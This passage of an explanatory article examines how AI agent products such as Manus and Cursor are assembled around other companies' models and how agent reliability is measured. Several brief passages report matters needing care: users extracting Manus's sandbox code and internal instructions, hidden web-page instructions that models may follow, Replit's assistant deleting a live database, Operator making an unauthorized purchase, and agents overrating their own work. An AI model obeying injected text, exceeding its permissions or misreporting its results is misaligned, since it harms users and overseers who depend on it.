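# Reliability limits of AI agents built on other companies' models

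## How an agent product is assembled around someone else's model

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as planning a trip or building a website, with a language model choosing each step. The model returns text, as it does in a chatbot, but some of that text is a command. Software runs the command on a computer, sends the result back to the model and asks for the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it.

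Many companies that sell agents build them on models trained by other companies. They rent a model over the internet from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or download one whose maker has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. Many products use the same few models. The sellers write the software around the model, so the agent's reliability depends on the work of at least two firms. It also depends on the length of the task, because each extra step adds another chance of error.

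The trained network is called a *foundation model*, or simply the model, and the company that trains and provides it is the *supplier*. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness. An *agent product* is a model and scaffold offered together as a system that carries out tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also defines an agent as a model and a scaffold. It points out that a model alone does not determine which information it receives, which actions it may take, where long-term records are stored or how the system recovers from a failure. The survey gives the scaffold six jobs: observation, context, the control loop, action, stored state, and verification.

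### Manus in March 2025

Manus, a general-purpose agent that the startup Butterfly Effect launched in March 2025, is a good example because its co-founder and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, has described its workings in unusual detail. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) recalls that the team first had to decide whether to train its own agent model, starting from an open one, or build on leading models that others had trained. At an earlier startup, Ji had trained models from scratch, but GPT-3 and its contemporaries made them irrelevant. The Manus team chose to build on other companies' models, which let it ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

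Outsiders soon found out which models Manus used. A user on X asked Manus for the code running in its sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works, and got it. The code pointed to Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji confirmed the basic design in reply, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). At the time, Manus used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone’s debating* adds that Ji also confirmed Browser Use was one of several open-source components.

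Manus also divided the work among an executor agent, a planner agent and a knowledge agent. "Agent" in this narrower sense means a separate series of model calls with its own instructions. Users dealt only with the executor, which had no access to the other agents' details. Ji said this helped keep the text in each call short. It also meant that people who tricked the executor into revealing Manus's internal instructions usually got invented ones.

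This was the design in early 2025. Although the central loop stayed the same, the team had reworked the design five times by that October, according to Ji in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*.

### The loop and its parts

Each turn of the loop begins with a *model call*, in which the scaffold sends the model a long text and gets a short one back. The long text contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the record each time, and the record grows with each turn. Ji reported that Manus sent the model about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each one it got back.

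That ratio explains much of the scaffold's design. Suppliers charge less for input that they have recently processed. In July 2025 a million input tokens cost $3 on Claude Sonnet, or $0.30 if they were already in the supplier's cache. The discount covers only text that matches the earlier call exactly from the beginning, up to the first changed token. So the scaffold adds new text to the end of the record and leaves the start unchanged. Even including the time to the second at the top of the instructions is expensive, because it changes between calls and the text after it loses the discount.

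The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can read when making each decision. In October 2025, Ji said that a million tokens was a common maximum, but that most models get worse and begin to repeat themselves at around 200,000. Manus's scaffold therefore shortens the history before that point. It first removes whatever it can fetch again, such as the contents of a file whose location it keeps. If that doesn't free enough room, a model summarizes the history by filling in a fixed form, with fields for the user's goal, the files changed and the point where it left off. A summary can omit a detail that is needed later, so the scaffold may save the full history to a file first.

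When the task needs an action, the model returns a *tool call*, which gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with, such as the browser and a web address. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the record. A *step* is one decision by the model, the action it triggers and the result. A *run* is all the steps in one attempt at a task. The average Manus task took around 50 tool calls.

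The scaffold can also limit which tools the model can choose. Manus's browser tools all have names that start with "browser_", and its command-line tools start with "shell_". The scaffold can confine the model to one group by writing the first letters of the model's reply. This works with both rented and downloaded models. In Ji's experience, long lists of tools cause wrong calls and sometimes calls to tools that do not exist. By October 2025, the model chose directly among only 10 or 20 basic tools, and the team had moved everything else into programs that the model could start by typing a command.

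The *planner* breaks the request into smaller tasks and keeps track of them. In the first months Manus also kept a to-do file, which the executor rewrote as it worked. Each rewrite put the goal back at the end of the record, where the model was less likely to overlook it. But updating the list took up roughly a third of the actions in some early runs, and the team later dropped the file and left the plan to the planner, which the executor calls like any other tool.

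The *browser* is a web browser that the scaffold operates for the model, opening addresses, clicking, scrolling and returning what is on the page. It runs inside the *sandbox*, along with the agent's files and commands. Manus also relied on another company, E2B, for its sandbox. According to Tizkova's case study on E2B's own blog, *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, Manus first tried Docker, a common way of isolating programs. Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start and did not offer a full operating system, while E2B's virtual machines start in about 150 milliseconds. Each task gets its own machine, and Manus explained in January 2026 that even formatting the whole disk harms nothing outside it. This isolation cannot undo actions that have already affected the outside world, such as sending an email.

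A *memory file* is a file in the sandbox where the model writes findings it will need later, so that they aren't lost when the scaffold shortens the record. The knowledge agent separately handles memory between tasks. It looks through the conversation for things worth keeping, such as a preference for Excel files, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

A *checker* is a test, program, model or person that judges whether a step or result is right. In Manus, the planner can review the executor's work, sometimes using a different model. KrASIA also described a validation agent that tests results for inconsistencies, but Ji's October 2025 list of agents doesn't include one.

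The *stopping rule* ends the run, usually when the model returns a final answer with no tool call in it. A sensible scaffold also limits steps, time or money, because a model can go on indefinitely without making progress. KrASIA reported that Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, ran into error messages and infinite loops when testing Manus in its first weeks.

### One task in ten steps

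Suppose a bakery owner types, "Compare five makers of cake boxes on price, minimum order and delivery time, and give me a spreadsheet." The run below is invented and shorter than most real ones, but it follows the Manus design of late 2025. The second column lists only the new input at each step, though the model also gets the earlier record every time.

| Step | New text the model reads | What the model returns | What the scaffold does |
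|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, the instructions and the tool list | A call to the planner | Makes a separate model call and adds the resulting plan to the record |
| 2 | The plan | A web search for makers of cake boxes | Runs the search and adds the results |
| 3 | Names and addresses of a dozen makers | The address of the first maker's price page | Opens it in the browser and adds the page's text |
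| 4 | A long price page | A note with the three figures, to save in a file | Writes the memory file in the sandbox |
| 5 | Confirmation that the file exists | The address of the second maker's price page | Tries to open it, gets an error and adds the error to the record |
| 6 | The error message | The address of the same maker's PDF catalogue, from the search results | Opens the catalogue and adds its text |
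| 7 | The catalogue | A request for three sub-agents, one for each remaining maker, with a form for their answers | Starts three new series of model calls and accepts only answers that fit the form |
| 8 | Three completed forms | A short program that builds the spreadsheet | Removes old page text to save room, keeps the addresses and runs the program |
| 9 | A message that the program wrote five rows | A command that looks for empty cells | Runs it and adds the result |
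| 10 | "No empty cells" | A final message with the spreadsheet attached | Finds no tool call, ends the run and shows the user the file |

Manus leaves the failed attempt at step 5 in the record, though a programmer's instinct might be to delete it and try again. Ji found that a model is less likely to repeat a failed action when the record includes it.

The form at step 7 guarantees the format of the sub-agent's answer, but not its accuracy. The main agent defines the fields, and the scaffold restricts what the sub-agent can generate so that the answer has to fit them. A price field will hold a number, but the number may be wrong. Suppose the page at step 3 gave a price per hundred boxes and the model recorded it as the price of one. The spreadsheet would still have five full rows, the search for empty cells would find no problem, and the baker would get a file with a large error in it. Nobody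 in this run checks the figures against the websites unless the baker does.

If the baker had also asked Manus to place an order, the run would have paused. Ji said in October 2025 that Manus requires the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a user who declines has to finish that part by hand.

### What Manus runs on now

Meta bought Manus in December 2025, but by April 2026 Chinese regulators had forbidden foreign investment in the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *China would not let Meta keep Manus*). Manus announced in August that it would become independent again and completed the separation on 1 September.

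Manus had changed its models well before the sale. By October 2025 it used no open models, which Ji attributed more to cost than to quality. An agent sends so much repeated input that caching determines its bill, and the big suppliers cache better than a startup can with open software. Manus used Claude for coding, Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning. Slack's *Data retention policy* page for the Manus app lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as its models.

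More recent posts give less detail about models and more about the scaffold. Manus 2.0, released on 28 September 2026, includes a new version of the in-house scaffold, called Cascade, according to the company's announcements in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026). Cascade loads specialized abilities only when a project needs them. In one configuration that Manus tested, it used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system and cost 32% less to run. These figures do not measure whether it completes more tasks correctly. In October, Manus told business customers that it picks the best language model for each part of a task, but it did not name any models, so customers cannot tell from the announcement whose model will handle a given step.

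Manus Flex, launched on 29 September 2026, separates the model from the scaffold around it about as cleanly as any product a customer can buy. Users can connect their own account with a supported model provider and choose the main model and its reasoning effort. Manus supplies the planning, the tools and the machines.

### Who can change what

The company that builds an agent can repair its own software but not the model, which another company owns. If Manus's instructions are unclear, its engineers can rewrite them the same day. If the model misreads tables in PDF catalogues, they can add a check, switch to another model or ask the supplier for help, but they cannot retrain Claude. Another example is a web page with hidden instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the user. Ji said an application company cannot fully defend against these pages by itself, and that Manus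 was working on the problem with Anthropic and Google.

| Layer | Who can change it | In Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier | Anthropic trains Claude; Manus could fine-tune Qwen because Alibaba lets others download it |
| Serving (speed, caching, price, available versions) | The supplier | The tenfold discount on cached input |
| Filters and safeguards in the model | The supplier | Defences against malicious web pages |
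| Choice of model | The product company, or the user with Flex | A different supplier for coding than for images |
| Prompts and the record | The product company | What the scaffold shortens, and when |
| Tools and sandbox | The product company, often with other firms' software | Browser Use, E2B |
| Checks and stopping rule | The product company | Forms that sub-agents must fill in |
| Permissions | The product company | Which actions wait for a person |
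| Task | The user | Five makers, three figures for each, one spreadsheet |
| Approvals | The user | Confirming a sensitive action or taking over |

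## What separates an agent product from a new model

*New model development* is training that changes a model's weights, and so changes what the model can do in any scaffold. If Anthropic trains Claude to read tables in PDF catalogues more accurately, every product that calls the new version improves, even if the product's maker does nothing. *Orchestration* changes what a model reads, which tools it has and what happens to its output, without changing its weights. If Manus began checking each price against the page it came from, the baker's spreadsheet would contain fewer errors, but Anthropic's other customers would gain nothing because Claude itself would not have changed.

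Some companies do both within a single product. Two tests help to separate the contributions.

### Swapping the model and cutting off the supplier

In the *swap test*, engineers replace the model and keep the scaffold. Any behavior that changes came from the model, and the rest came from the scaffold. After a swap, the cake-box agent might misread prices more or less often, but it would still have its browser and sandbox, and it would still wait for the baker's approval before placing an order. Engineers tune a scaffold to the model they have, so a new model may do badly at first only because the old instructions don't suit it.

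In the *cut-off test*, the supplier stops providing the model. A company that rents the model is left with software that has no model to call, while a company with its own copy of the weights can keep running them. The test measures only dependence, so a company can pass without developing anything, by downloading an open model and leaving it unchanged.

Manus was a mixed case in March 2025. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and The Decoder reported that the team was already trying out version 3.7. This amounted to a swap test, since the browser and sandbox stayed the same with either version. Manus also used Qwen models that it had fine-tuned. Changing their weights counts as model development, but measuring how much it added would require scores for the original Qwen models in the same jobs. If Anthropic had cut Manus off, the Qwen copies would have kept running, while everything that relied on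 Claude would have stopped. After Manus stopped using open models, it contributed only the orchestration.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor is a code editor with an agent that writes and changes programs. Users can choose among other companies' models, but the company behind Cursor also trains its own, called Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters whose maker, Moonshot, had published its weights. Moonshot confirmed this in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, adding that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

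Cursor first continued training Kimi on a large body of text, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring results. The attempts took place in a close copy of the product, with the same tools and a duplicate of Cursor's servers behind them. Cursor also took points off for poor use of those tools, such as making a to-do list and not finishing it.

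Cursor also ran the original Kimi in the same scaffold, so there are scores for the swap test. They come from three benchmarks. CursorBench is Cursor's own, built from its engineers' real coding sessions. The other two are public and cover fixing software in several programming languages and working through a command line.

| Model and scaffold | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
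|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |

With the scaffold held fixed, the new weights added 25 points on CursorBench, so Cursor improved the model as well as orchestrating it. The SWE-bench results are harder to interpret, because Composer beat Kimi by almost nine points in Cursor's scaffold, but Moonshot had already reported a score close to Composer's for the original Kimi. Perhaps much of the training taught Kimi to work with Cursor's tools, while Moonshot's own setup had suited it from the start. The two companies may also have run the test differently. On Terminal-Bench, most of the gain remains whichever Kimi score is the baseline.

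Running Composer 2 in somebody else's scaffold would help settle this, but Cursor scored it only in its own. The same problem arises with any model trained inside the scaffold it will be sold with. By definition, model development requires a change in what the model can do in *any* scaffold. If an improvement appears only with Cursor's tools, the weights are new, but the model is no more capable outside Cursor. Composer 2 probably has both general and Cursor-specific improvements, and the Terminal-Bench result suggests that the general ones are substantial.

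The later Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi. Cursor's *Composer* page offers it only through Cursor's own apps and developer kit, so outsiders have little chance to test it independently. Cursor also says it trains on live use. It gives customers a version, treats their reactions as a score and releases improved versions several times a day. A rival could download Kimi but wouldn't have Cursor's customers for this kind of training.

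In the cut-off test, Composer holds up well if Moonshot withdraws and less well if any other supplier does. Moonshot cannot take back weights that Cursor has already changed, though Cursor would still need machines to run them on. The rented models in the same editor are more exposed to a cut-off. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build. OpenAI had planned to end the product's access to OpenAI models on 12 November, then extended it without naming a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The scaffold remained in use after the change of owner and now also runs SpaceX's command-line coding tool, with models from Anthropic, Google and others.

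### When the laboratory sells the agent

Anthropic trains Claude and also writes the scaffold for its own coding agent, Claude Code, but the model and the scaffold are still separable. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine scaffolds that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench. Scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code, the lowest of the nine, to 79.8% in ForgeCode, another company's product.

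A better search tool in Claude Code is therefore orchestration, even though Anthropic wrote it, and a new version of Claude is model development. If both come out on the same day, users will notice that the agent has improved but won't be able to tell which change caused it. Under the cut-off test, Anthropic has no outside model supplier to lose, but its customers would lose both the model and the scaffold if Anthropic cut them off.

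### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, so regulators have to decide when changing someone else's model makes a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, it does if the change significantly alters the model's generality, its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out that the guidelines are not binding.

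Because that is hard to judge, the European Commission chose a numerical threshold as a proxy. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and describes such cases as exceptional. Often the company won't know how much computation the original took. If it can't estimate the amount either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

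Orchestration involves no training, so Manus could redesign its scaffold every month without approaching the threshold. Its fine-tuned Qwen models probably fell well below it too. Composer 2.5 looks like one of the exceptions. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's total training computation to its own work and the rest to the two versions of Kimi it was built on. If Cursor counts computation the way the Commission does, its share is more than five times the original's, or about 17 times the threshold. Cursor would then be a provider, with duties limited to its modifications.

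The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that any further training by the original provider, however large, is part of the same model's life cycle. So if Anthropic gave Claude a great deal of extra training for use in Claude Code, the guidelines would treat the result as the same model, while the definition used here would count that training as new model development. The Commission's threshold determines which company must provide which paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent has improved, because a scaffold that adds 20 points to a test score uses no training computation.

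### The "mere wrapper" argument

People who dismiss a product as a "mere wrapper" usually reason that an agent's ability lies in its model's weights. Since the product's maker didn't change the weights, they conclude that the product is no advance.

The claim about ability has plenty of support. Within Cursor's scaffold, changing the model moved CursorBench scores from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench varied by more than 20 points across scaffolds, with the same weights. For skills such as planning or debugging, it seems right that better scaffolds only brought out ability Opus already had. That explanation doesn't work for facts and tools, because this week's price of cake boxes is not in any model's weights, and a model without a browser cannot look it up. Even when the skill is in the weights, the buyer still has to get a good scaffold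 from somebody before the skill is of any use.

Whether an agent's maker changed any of the underlying model's weights is a factual question, and the answer differs between companies. Manus had stopped changing weights by October 2025, while Cursor was changing them on a large scale.

An agent product can be an advance even if its maker changed nothing in the model and the model could already do every task the product does. The argument that such a product is no advance is weakest at its final step, which assumes that greater ability is the only kind of advance. A baker who gets a correct spreadsheet nine times out of ten is better off than one who gets it seven times out of ten, even if both agents are capable of the job. An agent's maker can work on raising that rate without changing the model's weights.

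When a rented model improves, products built on it may improve immediately without any work by their makers, and rivals can rent the same model the same day. A company that sells orchestration should therefore be able to show that its product does better than the same model in an ordinary scaffold.

### Manus on freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares Manus with the kinds of models it runs on. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files. Three human judges then compared its work on each project with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the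 share of projects on which the agent's work was judged acceptable.

Manus came first in October 2025 with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, all in scaffolds that the testers chose. Manus's lead over Sonnet amounts to about one project, which is too small to support a conclusion. The judges also compared the agents' work in pairs, which produced a finer score. Manus scored 68 points above Sonnet on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so judges would prefer its work roughly three times out of five. The human professionals scored almost 500 points above Manus. Manus may have added something to the models, but it uses several of them, so comparing it with Sonnet alone cannot isolate the effect of its scaffold.

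Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A scaffold can check a video's length or whether a file opens, but it can do much less about poor quality, such as a drawing that looks like a child's.

The best rate has since risen to 15.8%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists these results at the top:

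| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% |
| Manus 1.0, Manus 1.5 and GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |

These standings end in mid-2026 and don't include Manus 2.0. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when the testers had results for only 218 of the projects. Their first estimate for the model was 16.1%.

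The testers changed the scaffold as well as the models, so better weights may not explain the whole rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes running the three newest models in Claude Code or Codex, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acts as a critic and sends work back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 isolates the model's effect better, because both ran in Claude Code with the same additions. The rate nearly doubled between them, and apart from the effect of the larger budget, that gain came from the model.

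Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. The agents still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while current models finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. The hours a person needs are therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed on this kind of mixed work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the projects are too well defined and self-contained to represent a whole profession. The agent never has to ask a client to clarify the brief, for example, so even a high score would not show that it could do the whole job.

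### What a later model can absorb

A more worrying argument is that agent makers' work may not last, because next year's model may do by itself whatever a scaffold adds this year. Guo and colleagues call this internalization, and describe developers training planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights.

Cursor trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries of long runs, whereas Manus has a model fill in a form. In training, the score for the final result also applies to the summaries, so the model learns to keep the details that later steps need. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarizing prompt. A company that had spent months perfecting such a prompt would have little reason to keep it.

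Still, a model can only absorb decisions, such as when to summarize, plan or look at a page again. The weights do not contain a browser or a sandbox, and they cannot guarantee that an order waits for the baker's approval, because that guarantee has to hold even when the model makes a mistake. Guo and colleagues likewise expect the scaffold to remain, with developers choosing how much behaviour to train into the model and how much to leave in software. The newest models on the Remote Labor Index also had not learned all the checking that a model might learn. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and that a separate critic improved the results.

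Orchestration can therefore be a real but temporary advance. A product maker that wants a more lasting one can start training models, as Cursor did, but that takes far more computing power than writing software. Cursor cited access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit of the sale. SpaceX's AI division had already trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and also sells it outside the editor. The two are now training a much larger model from scratch rather than building on Kimi, with ten times the total computation.

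## What reliability means and how it is measured

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One fails the same tenth of the tasks every time, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task, easy or hard. A test that runs each task once and reports the average cannot show this difference.

Average success measures *capability*, which is whether an agent can do a task at all. The time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, also measures capability. *Reliability* is whether an agent succeeds repeatedly and despite small changes, and whether its failures are predictable and do limited harm.

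Running each task several times shows the difference between the bakery's two agents. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The agent's score on each measure is the average over all the tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
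|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

Each task's p has to be raised to the eighth power before averaging across tasks. The steady agent's p is 1 on nine-tenths of the tasks and 0 on the others, so its pass^8 is still 90%. The erratic agent's p is 0.9 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power would give about 43% for both agents and hide the difference.

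Pass@8 ranks the erratic agent higher. That ranking is fair if something can pick the correct attempt out of eight, as automatic tests can for some programs. But a baker who has eight spreadsheets and can't tell which is right gains nothing from the extra seven.

The baker can safely give the steady agent most of the work. A few trials might show that it always fails on box makers who publish their prices only as scanned catalogues. The baker would then do those comparisons by hand and leave the rest to the agent, which would make no errors on them. The baker can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, because it is equally likely to fail on every kind of task. Somebody has to check all its results, and if checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent saves no time.

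This advantage depends on recognizing the bad tasks in advance. Most tasks in a real business are new, so knowing that an agent repeatedly fails one exact task helps only if it fails similar tasks too. If the steady agent's failures had nothing visible in common, the baker would be little better off than with the erratic one.

### Four dimensions borrowed from safety engineering

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. To find out where, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. The group, based at Princeton University, found that engineers in these fields keep evaluating the same four qualities:

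- *Consistency* is whether the system behaves the same way when it runs repeatedly under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions change or something breaks.
- *Predictability* is whether the system can recognize when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety* is how bad the consequences are when it does fail.

"Safety" here covers only harm from mistakes in ordinary work, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database or OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorized purchase. It does not cover deliberate attacks or an agent's broader values.

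Rabanser and colleagues split the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeeded, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
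| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by its mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording |
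| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, among tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful task had higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
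| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did, counting low as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 |

The bakery's two agents differ in outcome consistency. The steady agent scores 1, because its p is always 0 or 1, and the erratic agent scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the metric means little without the success rate.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence is no lower on the tasks it fails. Users who want to know which results to check need an agent with good discrimination.

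The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could get an excellent score.

### How the Princeton group ran its tests

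The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and uses two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 165 of these questions. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles airline customer service, with a simulated customer and a booking database. It can issue refunds, change flights and cancel tickets.

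Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised predictability and safety scores for almost every agent. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer gets marked down as overconfident. With only 26 tasks, each one counts for almost four percentage points, so a narrow lead means little.

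Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the models' *temperature* to zero where it could, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing each word. Some variation still remains, because suppliers' computers process many requests together and small rounding differences can change the output. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their suppliers' default settings.

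The group then varied the conditions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with changes like "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Simulated faults, including failed logins and broken tool calls, occurred with 20% probability. Other runs had renamed fields or different date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded, and a language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

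### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The three suppliers' best models had similar scores, so choosing a different supplier would not have solved the problem.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's latest results, averages results from the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

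Part of that contrast comes from the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and it was already high for weak models, so it had little room to rise. Distance from a perfect score is a fairer comparison, and it shows a gap that is real but smaller than the raw ranges suggest. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

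Most of the difference in reliability between agents comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency has little relation to accuracy. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 for consistency, while another with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.72. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

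Still, the best agents are closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. On the cleaned τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If its chance of success had been 79.5% on every task, five runs per task would have given an outcome consistency of about 0.48. So most of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, though a user would still need some way to recognize them.

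### Broken tools did less damage than new wording

Agents coped well with technical failures. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, which means they kept at least 95% of their normal success rate. Only two scored that high when the instructions were reworded, and the lowest score was 0.76.

Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a failed tool changes the task while a paraphrase only rewords it. One possible reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which gives the model a reason to try again, whereas a rephrased request that misleads the model produces no such message. The simulated faults may also have been too easy, and the group notes that they cover only some of the changes agents face in practice.

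Sensitivity to wording is the harder weakness for a company that sells agents to deal with. Its engineers can write software that retries a failed call, but they can't control how customers phrase their requests. New models have improved modestly, and GPT-5.5 did no worse on τ-bench when requests were paraphrased.

### Confidence often failed to identify the failures

Recent models, especially Claude models, are much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54. A user who checked only its least confident answers would have found few more mistakes than by checking the same number of answers at random.

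An agent's calibration can improve without its confidence becoming more informative. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task is badly calibrated if it succeeds half the time and perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 90% of the time. Rising accuracy may therefore explain part of the improvement in calibration, but it does not by itself improve discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures.

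This matters to anyone who wants an agent to hand difficult cases to a person. For example, the scaffold can send every task below 70% confidence to a human, but this works only if the tasks the agent would get wrong tend to be below 70%.

### Fewer broken rules, but some serious ones

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5 had a compliance score of 0.936, so it broke a rule in about one in every 16 conversations. Its harm score was 0.40, which means the average severity of those cases was 0.60, between medium and high.

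Its safety score was nevertheless 0.96, because the formula multiplies the 6.4% rate of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. That is a reasonable measure of total risk, but an airline would also want to know how large the wrong refunds were. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the language model judging the violations may have made mistakes.

### Two corrections to the study

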